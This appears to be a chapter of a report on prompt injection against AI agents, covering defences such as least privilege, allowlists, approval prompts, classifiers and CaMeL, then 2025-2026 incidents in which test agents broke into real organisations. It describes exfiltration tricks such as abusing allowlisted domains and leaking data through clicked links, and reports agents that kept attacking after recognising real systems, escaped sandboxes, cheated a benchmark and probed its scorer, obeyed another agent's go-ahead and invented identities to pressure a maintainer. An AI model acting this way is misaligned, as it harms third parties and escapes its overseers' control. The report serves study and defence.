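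Copies of an agent share its weaknesses, so a trick that works on one can work on all of them. But a maker that improves its model or its safeguards can also protect all its users at once, whereas training lowered the hospital employees' failure rate by less than two percentage points.

### Injections on the public web

The tests above measure what happens when an attack reaches an agent, but not how often attacks reach agents. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion web pages each month.

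Its researchers first searched for phrases common in injections. Most matches were harmless, because articles and research papers about prompt injection quote examples. A Gemini model then classified the text as either part of the page's subject or suspiciously out of place, and people reviewed the results.

Many of the injections that remained were jokes, such as a request that assistants change their tone. Some site owners asked for particular details to appear in summaries of their pages. Others tried to make assistants recommend their business, or to keep AI systems away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of the injections were meant to steal data, and several sites contained instructions for an agent to delete the files on its user's machine. Google thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to work. It also found little sign that attackers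 were using the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

The malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not give the number of pages, so the increase could be from a very small base. It also did not measure whether any agent followed the instructions. In March, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had reported a more purposeful case, in which someone had hidden text to try to get a scam advertisement past an AI ad reviewer.

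Google's method probably missed the most careful attacks. A search for known phrases would not find a note written like an office procedure, as in *The Agent Clicks Approve*. Many sites can recognise agents, and such a site could show them the injection while showing Common Crawl's crawler an ordinary page. The archive also leaves out most social media, pages behind a login, and all private email, and the attacks on Copilot and Deep Research arrived by email.

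## What limits an agent's reach and how well the limits hold

Developers can train a model to ignore planted instructions, and they can screen the content it reads, but both measures work only when a model judges that content correctly. Ordinary software enforces network rules, spending caps and access tokens with narrow permissions, so these restrict what the agent can do even if the model follows an attacker's instructions.

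### Training, filters and written rules

OpenAI trained a model to attack its browser agent, as described in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). The attacking model proposes an instruction to plant, tests it in a simulator of the agent's response, and revises it. OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that worked. In one successful attack, an email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The user had asked only for an out-of-office reply, but the agent sent the letter.

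This kind of training helps most against attacks that resemble ones the maker has already found. Filters for suspicious text have a similar weakness. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C warns that an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways to avoid a filter for known phrases. Many published defences have failed once attackers adapted to them.

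Programmers also often write their own rules for a coding agent, such as "never commit secrets", in a text file that the model reads with the rest of its input. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared security rules in these files with the controls built into the agent. A classifier estimated that 16.6% of the rules had a matching control, but a check against human labels suggested that the true share was well below that. A permission setting can block a command, a file or a website, but it can't detect whether a file contains a secret.

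### Least privilege

Security engineers try to give a program only the access its task requires, a principle called least privilege. The table shows how this principle applies to the request for a train ticket and a calendar entry.

| Limit | Applied to the train request | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow token | The assistant can edit the calendar but not open the user's mail | Change any event in the calendar |
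| Site allowlist | The browser opens only the rail operator's site | Misuse anything that site allows |
| Logged-out browsing | The assistant compares fares without the user's account | Show her a false fare |
| Separate account | The assistant signs in to an account with no past bookings | Misuse whatever that account holds |
| Spending cap | The card refuses payments over £150 | Spend £150 |
| Isolated machine | Commands run where none of her files are stored | Use the files and connections that the machine does have |
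| Restricted outgoing traffic | The harness blocks requests to unfamiliar addresses | Send data through any channel left open |

A developer can often set a tighter limit than the service offers. Google's narrowest suitable permission lets an agent create, change or delete any event in a calendar. If the harness gives the model only a tool for creating events, the model cannot change or delete them unless it also has a shell that can read the access token.

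Isolating an agent also leaves gaps. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs) permits outgoing mail, a planted instruction can still make the agent send private data in a plausible email. OpenClaw can run each session's tool calls in a separate container, according to Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta*, but users have to switch this on. OpenClaw's documentation says the container "is not a perfect security boundary".

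### Gaps in lists of approved addresses

An allowlist names the addresses an agent may contact, but the owner of an approved address may let strangers receive data there. Willison (2026) collects several examples. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, could by default connect only to approved domains, including Anthropic's API. In January 2026 the security company PromptArmor planted an instruction containing an attacker's API key, and the agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account without contacting any unapproved address.

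Google's programming tool Antigravity had a similar gap because its default list of allowed sites included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and read what arrives there. Antigravity's file tools also blocked access to a file containing the user's cloud credentials, so the Gemini model printed the file with a shell command. Salesforce had left an expired domain on its list of allowed sites, and researchers who registered it received customer data.

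A model can leak information through the links it opens, even when rules limit which web addresses it can open and it never composes an address itself. Anthropic allowed Claude's fetching tool to open links on pages it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with one link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude, falsely, that it had to find its user's profile by following the letters of her name. Each click gave the site one letter, and Paul obtained a user's name, home city and employer. By July 2026, Anthropic had closed the gap by stopping the tool from following links inside fetched pages, which also prevents some legitimate browsing.

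OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which began reaching personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, restricts outgoing requests more broadly. A planted instruction can still distort an answer, but an attacker has fewer ways to extract data. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode is meant for people at higher risk and makes ChatGPT less useful. Willison infers that ChatGPT's ordinary settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

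### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) identified three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, find the data and send it, but the theft fails if the agent lacks any one of them.

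Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until an attack gets through. He also warns that users can create the dangerous combination themselves by connecting tools from different companies. Each company may have secured its own tool without knowing what the others can do.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

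- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, Meta says the agent should work under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Property C is broader than Willison's outward channel because it includes actions like deleting a file or changing a setting. Meta's rule would therefore prevent an attacker from emptying someone's inbox, which Willison's rule would allow because the attacker doesn't need to receive any data.

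An agent can also change which two properties it has. It might search the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outward connections before it opens internal documents. Any instruction it picked up on the web would remain in the conversation, but the agent would have no way to send the documents out. Alternatively, the agent could start a new session with an empty conversation, which works only if its memory does not carry over text from the old session.

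### A mail assistant under each restriction

Suppose an assistant can summarise a user's new mail, search her old messages and send replies. A stranger emails it an instruction to find her password-reset messages and forward them to him. With all three capabilities, the assistant might do so. The table shows what happens when its developer removes one of them.

| Capability removed | Restriction | Effect on the theft | What the user loses |
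|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | The assistant reads mail only from approved senders | The stranger's email never reaches the model | Help with mail from new customers, shops or acquaintances |
| Private data | The assistant works in a separate mailbox with no old mail | The model may obey but finds nothing to steal | Replies that draw on earlier messages |
| Outward channel | The assistant writes drafts and cannot send them | The model may find the messages but cannot forward them | Replies sent while she is away |

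An attacker can still get past a list of approved senders by taking over a friend's account, or if the friend forwards a message containing the attacker's instruction. Giving the assistant a separate mailbox works better for a shop's public enquiries than for personal email. The assistant could still send spam in the shop's name, a risk that Meta says its rule does not cover.

Willison and Meta both accept any of the three removals, but closing the outward channel usually limits the assistant least. It can still read everything and prepare replies, and the user only has to send them. The developer must close every outward route, including messages to the user herself, because even these can leak data. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. In May 2026, Willison described an attack in which such a message contained an image stored on an attacker's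 server. When the user opened the message, her mail program requested the image from that server, and the address it requested could include a link for downloading her files.

Many users will want the assistant to send mail, so its developer may add an approval prompt instead of removing that ability. The protection then depends on the user noticing a dangerous request.

### How often people approve dangerous actions

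Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't show that they approve without reading, because a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 99% were harmless.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that many testers had stopped reading the prompts.

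The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the test measured. They also worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage their own files, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic commissioned the study and sells the automatic reviewer that the study compared with people.

In another study, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions and refused dangerous requests more often when the approval prompt showed them the evidence they needed (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*). In one scenario, a user wants to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look acceptable, and a conventional prompt does not show what the file contains.

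| Information in the prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

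Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The additional gain from rearranging that information could be due to chance, and the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory. Even with the best prompt, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as with the shortest prompt. Someone who faces a hundred prompts a day may not spend half a minute on each.

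People may also approve an action because they like it, even though they never asked for it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. People who reviewed every action approved those seven 40.3% of the time. About 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many may have found helpful, but 35% let it read private messages.

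A second group saw only the actions that an automatic reviewer had flagged. The reviewer flagged all seven unauthorised actions, and people still approved 46.1% of them. So even a detector that misses nothing may give limited protection if a person makes the final decision.

Yan also had a third group set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until later, and then approved two-thirds of the unauthorised actions the agent asked about. Their rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but blocked fewer unauthorised actions than reviewing everything did. Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group, so assignment was not fully random.

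Permission prompts about files can be particularly hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with coding agents and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script does.

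Fewer, better-timed checks may help. People rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them for approval, compared with 3% of its permission requests, although they may have rejected many plans for reasons unrelated to safety. In a 48-person experiment, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming progress during a task cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. That experiment measured efficiency, so it doesn't show that people would catch more attacks. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a 303-person study of agents that deceive their users, concluded that effective warnings should interrupt the work and be easy to check.

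### Automatic reviewers

Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the commands in the test with 1,053 people, and its success rate did not fall as sessions got longer. People caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so having both review every command would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

The classifier is a model, and its judgements can be wrong. It missed 7% of a set of artificial attacks designed to fool it, even after the safety company Apollo Research helped Anthropic strengthen it. Anthropic has a category of actions the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company, but the classifier still has to recognise when an action belongs in that category.

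Anthropic also commissioned an outside test of 72 prompt injection scenarios, each tried ten times. With the classifier on, no attempt succeeded against its three newest models. Repeating a scenario gives less information than trying a new one, and with only 72 scenarios, the true share of similar scenarios that could work might still be as high as about 4%. These results are for Claude Code. Some of the scenarios involved operating a browser, but they used the tester's own browser tools and so did not test the safeguards in Anthropic's Chrome extension. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would make automatic review the default in most of its apps.

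Willison thinks the classifier is better than constant prompts but doubts that it solves prompt injection. He gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some files with a second package before running its tests. The request looks like ordinary setup work, but the second package steals data. A classifier given only the command has little basis for blocking it.

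### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, which researchers from Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on Willison's earlier "dual LLM" design, which uses two models with different access. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find her hotel booking and email the check-in time to her sister:

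1. A planning model sees the request and the list of tools but none of the user's mail. It writes a short program that lists every action.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It searches the mail and stores the hotel's message without showing it to the planning model.
3. A second, "quarantined" model reads the message and extracts the check-in time. It has no tools, so it can only return a value.
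4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks those labels against a security policy and either allows or refuses the call.

In simplified form, the program might read:

```
message = search_mail("hotel booking")
time    = quarantined_model(message, "check-in time")
send_mail(to=sister, body=time)
```

Suppose the hotel's message also contains a planted instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger. The quarantined model may follow the instruction, but at worst it will return the wrong text as the check-in time, because the program has no line that forwards the inbox and the message can't add one.

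An attacker may also change the data inside a planned action, which is the problem the labels address. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL's policies check each tool call along with its arguments and their labels. In the hotel example, a policy could accept the sister's address because the user supplied it, and refuse an address from a stranger's email.

CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with planted instructions, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The loss is modest partly because AgentDojo's tools have clear functions, such as sending an email or reading a calendar.

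Some tasks do not fit the design. If the user writes, "do whatever my manager's email asks", the planning model cannot write the program without reading the email. Plans with branches can also leak information. If a plan sends a message only when a private email mentions an illness, anyone who sees whether the message arrives learns whether the email mentions one, even if the message contains no private data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that labels that track data but not such branches are not enough to protect every plan. CaMeL has a stricter mode designed to prevent this leak. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that such systems often relax their guarantees to stay usable.

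### Several agents and a live screen

Connecting several protected agents can break the protection. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, another coordinated the work and the third sent messages. The user asked the system to send a summary to a colleague called Julie, but the database contained an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

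The first two agents treated the planted instruction as data. The coordinator then put the summary, including the instruction, into its request to the third agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the instruction and added an email to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In a test with several agents, 0.0% of attacks succeeded against their version, multi-CaMeL, compared with 0.2% when each agent used ordinary CaMeL and 12.9% with no CaMeL. The small gap between the two versions suggests that the test's attacks rarely exploited the flaw, but the job-applicant attack shows that the flaw exists. Agents using multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though the drop was modest with the strongest models.

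Browser agents are harder to protect because they usually look at the screen before choosing each action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model wrote a plan in advance, with branches for many possible screens. A second model reported what was on the screen, and the interpreter chose the matching branch. An average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

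This system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, the desktop benchmark. An attacker could not add an action to the plan, but could trick the agent into following a harmful branch of it. For example, a page might show an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. The plan includes closing cookie notices, so the agent clicks the advertisement and opens the attacker's site.

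Security policies help less with clicks than with email. A policy can check the recipient of a message, but a click is specified as a pair of screen coordinates, and its effect depends on what the page shows there. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and using an independent model to confirm each click. They built attacks aimed at each check and concluded that any such defence for a computer-using agent can reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

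### Official views on eliminating prompt injection

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It said guaranteeing protection every time is difficult, but it expected to make attacks harder and more expensive. It advised Atlas users to browse logged out where possible, give the agent narrow tasks and check its confirmation requests carefully.

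Writing for the NCSC in the same month, David C argued that prompt injection may never have a complete fix because models do not separate instructions from data. He advises developers to assume that an attacker could use any tool the model can call. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be a poor choice for it.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection first among the risks for applications built on language models. OWASP says in its 2025 guidance that it is unclear whether any foolproof prevention exists. The US standards institute NIST similarly advised designers in March 2025 to assume that injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted material.

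Some makers have since become more confident. After Anthropic published its results for automatic review in August 2026, one of its employees wrote that it should have titled the article "defeating the lethal trifecta". In the article itself, Anthropic was more cautious. It said that the classifier does not eliminate risk and recommended human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

CaMeL prevents planted text from adding an action to the plan, while Lockdown Mode restricts where data can go. Both can work even if the model obeys planted text, so they are compatible with the official doubts. Their guarantees are valuable but narrow, since a user protected by either could still receive a false check-in time.

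David C recommends limits of this kind, enforced by ordinary software, and cites a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. The rule is that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Under this rule, an assistant that had read a stranger's travel blog could do no more to the user's calendar than the blogger could. It could tell the user about the 10:15 to London, but she would have to add it herself.

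## What incidents in 2025 and 2026 show

Most of the attacks described so far were demonstrations by researchers. In 2025 and 2026, companies and one government institute also reported agents that had reached real systems without permission. The main causes were people misusing agents, wrongly configured tests, and agents going beyond their scope. Nearly all the well-documented cases happened during testing or training, usually with safeguards used in customer products switched off, so they are better evidence of what agents can do than of how often a product such as a shopping assistant misbehaves.

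### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity that it later traced to a spying operation, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, describes the operators as a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators tried to get into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

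The group used Claude through customer accounts. Claude is trained to refuse such work, but the group lied about the purpose of the task. Anthropic says they succeeded in a small number of cases. The company banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*.

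Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation on its own, but people chose the targets. It was a delegated system rather than an independent one by the six questions used earlier, because an operator started the task and could have stopped it.

The account depends almost entirely on Anthropic, which held the logs and did not name the victims. More cases of misuse followed. Malpedia, a malware catalogue run by a German research institute, attaches 37 group labels to Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse.

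### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company, Anthropic searched its own records for similar behaviour. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems. The six runs affected three organisations.

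All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, a company that builds such tests, had supplied the environments. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines had a live connection because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic's instructions also didn't list which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

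The most serious of the three cases involved Claude Opus 4.7. The exercise's fictional company shared its name with a real website, and in four runs Claude attacked the real company, taking credentials and gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, Claude eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it didn't stop.

In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Claude needed an email address to publish the package, and it tried to get a phone number to sign up for one. It could not find a free number or the money to pay for one. This slowed Claude down, but it eventually opened an account with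 a provider that did not require a phone number.

In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and identified the three cases the next day. It told the organisations on 27 July, though it could reach only two of them at first, and neither of those had noticed the intrusion.

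A fourth case came to light in August, while Anthropic was gathering records for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system in January 2026. The first search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Cases involving Meta and Google models also occurred in tests run by Irregular.

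A wrong network setting let Claude reach these organisations, but it doesn't fully explain why Claude attacked them. In July, Anthropic described the cases as closer to operational failures than failures of the model, largely because Claude kept calling the internet a simulation in its reasoning. Anthropic withdrew that judgement after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but still took offensive actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

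The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of each action without the preceding conversation. These copies were much more likely to interpret the results as coming from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning in the incident was biased towards carrying on.

In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 roughly 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they could behave better or worse on the real internet.

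Anthropic also checked whether its safeguards would have caught the first three cases. The classifiers in Claude Fable 5, a publicly released model, would have blocked all three, and the automatic reviewer in Claude Code would have blocked two. A newer monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

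### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks.

OpenAI had tried to isolate these agents from the internet and from one another. They ran on virtual machines without direct internet access and could install software only through an internal service. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got past both restrictions, and an unreleased research model drove most of the activity. OpenAI had removed the safeguards that its customers' products have so that it could measure what the models could do.

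According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, between 10 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had also used accounts belonging to four people or organisations on four other services. By 19 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

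METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with fellow AI safety organisation Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents that communicated on an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

The 700 agents that turned to hacking outsiders were most of the 1,200 that found and used the board, but a small share of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. If it launched 20,000, for example, the 700 would be 3.5% of them. The 700 also did not act independently of one another, because many joined after reading what others had posted.

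The agents were trying to pass their test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents had quickly found a way to get the right answers by cheating, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got them. METR found that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

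Some agents described the attack as unethical in their reasoning and left the board. Others raised the same objection but continued. One paused because the target was outside its task, then resumed when another agent posted a go-ahead, which it treated as authorisation. This resembles prompt injection, because the go-ahead came from an agent with no authority to give it.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and the company connected its agents to the intrusion the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI made the connection after it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

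Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, a team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised service offline, repaired it and restarted its tests two days later. OpenAI estimates that the monitor it now runs on models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

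### The Medicare statistics portal

Three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, another OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website, early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on documents released to the Australian parliament, says that OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then got into the portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

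The agent's task required only reading, and the portal had public pages, but the agent also retrieved material that wasn't public. OpenAI told the Australian government that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed files on the server and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, personal information or credentials.

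This case is arguably more relevant to people who use AI assistants than the Hugging Face one. A model's task in ExploitGym is to hack something, so going too far is an extension of the task, whereas a question about medical spending is an everyday research request. However, the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards, so the case doesn't show that a released product would do the same.

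Nobody noticed the breach for almost two months. By 12 August OpenAI had found it in a review of past test and training runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff saw it about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

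OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, some of it non-public. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He agreed that the breach might never have become known without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents took unintended actions.

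The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) adds that OpenAI is checking its tests back to November 2025, so the number may grow. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that OpenAI alerted the New South Wales government to another, newer hack within 48 hours. Kwon credited an alarm that now sounds when a model in training uses the internet in a way it shouldn't.

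### Ten runs out of 122 at the AI Security Institute

Only one of these cases, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes the data needed to calculate an incident rate. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026, using seven models. In ten of those runs, or about 8%, an agent acted against real people or organisations without AISI's authorisation. AISI counted 19 such actions.

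AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access for downloading tools, so they did not have to break out of anything to get online. It had also switched off the developers' classifiers. The boundary was the scope of the exercise, in which the agents were supposed to attack a simulated network. AISI had not told them to leave real people alone, because it had not thought that necessary.

In the most serious incident, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. Agents also sent harmful files to real people, and one left public messages that helped later agents working on the same exercise. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

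AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. They stopped every run within an hour. The alert came from general network monitoring because the exercise itself had no live monitoring.

The 8% depends heavily on which models AISI happened to test:

```
Mythos 5:            9 of 43 runs = about 21%
GPT-5.6 Sol:         1 of 35 runs = about 3%
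Five other models:   0 of 44 runs
```

The figure would have been higher if Mythos 5 had made up more of the runs, and about 1% without it. The runs also weren't fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. Even the figure for one model is therefore less certain than it would be from 43 independent trials.

None of these percentages applies to consumer products. AISI ran one hacking exercise many times, while people ask assistants to do thousands of things, very few of which involve attacking a computer. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the exercise appear impossible to solve within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs.

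Safeguards can make a large difference. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym tasks with ChatGPT's ordinary harness and instructions, its model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell by as much as a factor of 100 or more. That reduction can't be applied to AISI's 8% to estimate a rate for ChatGPT, because the two tests used different tasks and mostly different models.

The 8% figure is not an upper limit either, because AISI's agents had no access to a user's mailbox, saved card or signed-in accounts, and nobody planted instructions for them to find. Consumer tasks give an agent less reason to attack a stranger's server, but the agent can harm its own user in more ways.

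Anthropic's figure of six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is not a reliable second rate. Anthropic counted all runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, not only those in which it went online and came across a real system. The count also left out the runs that the first search missed, including the one behind the fourth case.

### How long the agents went unnoticed

| Case | When the agent acted | Who noticed | When they noticed |
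|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | 2025 | Anthropic | Mid-September 2025 |
| Test of early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Anthropic, reviewing old runs | August 2026 |
| Three other Claude tests | From April 2026 | Anthropic, reviewing old runs | 24 July 2026 |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | OpenAI, reviewing old runs | By 12 August 2026 |
| Hugging Face | 10 to 13 July 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | By 16 July, then 19 July 2026 |
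| AISI exercise | 25 to 28 July 2026 | AISI's security staff | 28 July 2026 |

In the cases that came to light within days, someone was monitoring a network. In the cases that took longer to discover, the developer already had a record of what the agent had done, but nobody had read it. Anthropic and OpenAI found those cases only after the Hugging Face attack prompted them to look.

Apart from Hugging Face and the maintainer who rejected the code in AISI's exercise, there is little sign that any affected organisation detected the agents on its own. Detection can be hard because a visit by an agent that uses a valid password or an overlooked weakness can look much like ordinary traffic.

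### Pauses and new restrictions

Each organisation restricted its own agents afterwards. AISI disabled its staff's access to the most capable models during the emergency. It now requires a specific justification before an exercise can use the internet, and is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

Anthropic responded with a partial pause. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It also set requirements that outside partners must meet before they can run unreleased models without safeguards. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) refers to a temporary halt in AI training, which suggests that all training stopped, a broader pause than Anthropic described.

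OpenAI locked away the research model behind the Hugging Face attack. In August it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its findings on 26 August. It now requires a monitor to read the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in this kind of training or in tests. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

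These measures did not prevent another failure. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and then said it would pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

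The pause did not end customers' access to agents. Days later, on 29 September, OpenAI launched its always-on dots. On 17 November, it released GPT-6.2 Astra in ChatGPT Work, which can use a browser and connected apps. That release suggests the restriction had at least partly ended by then, but it doesn't show what OpenAI now allows during training.

### What the published accounts leave out

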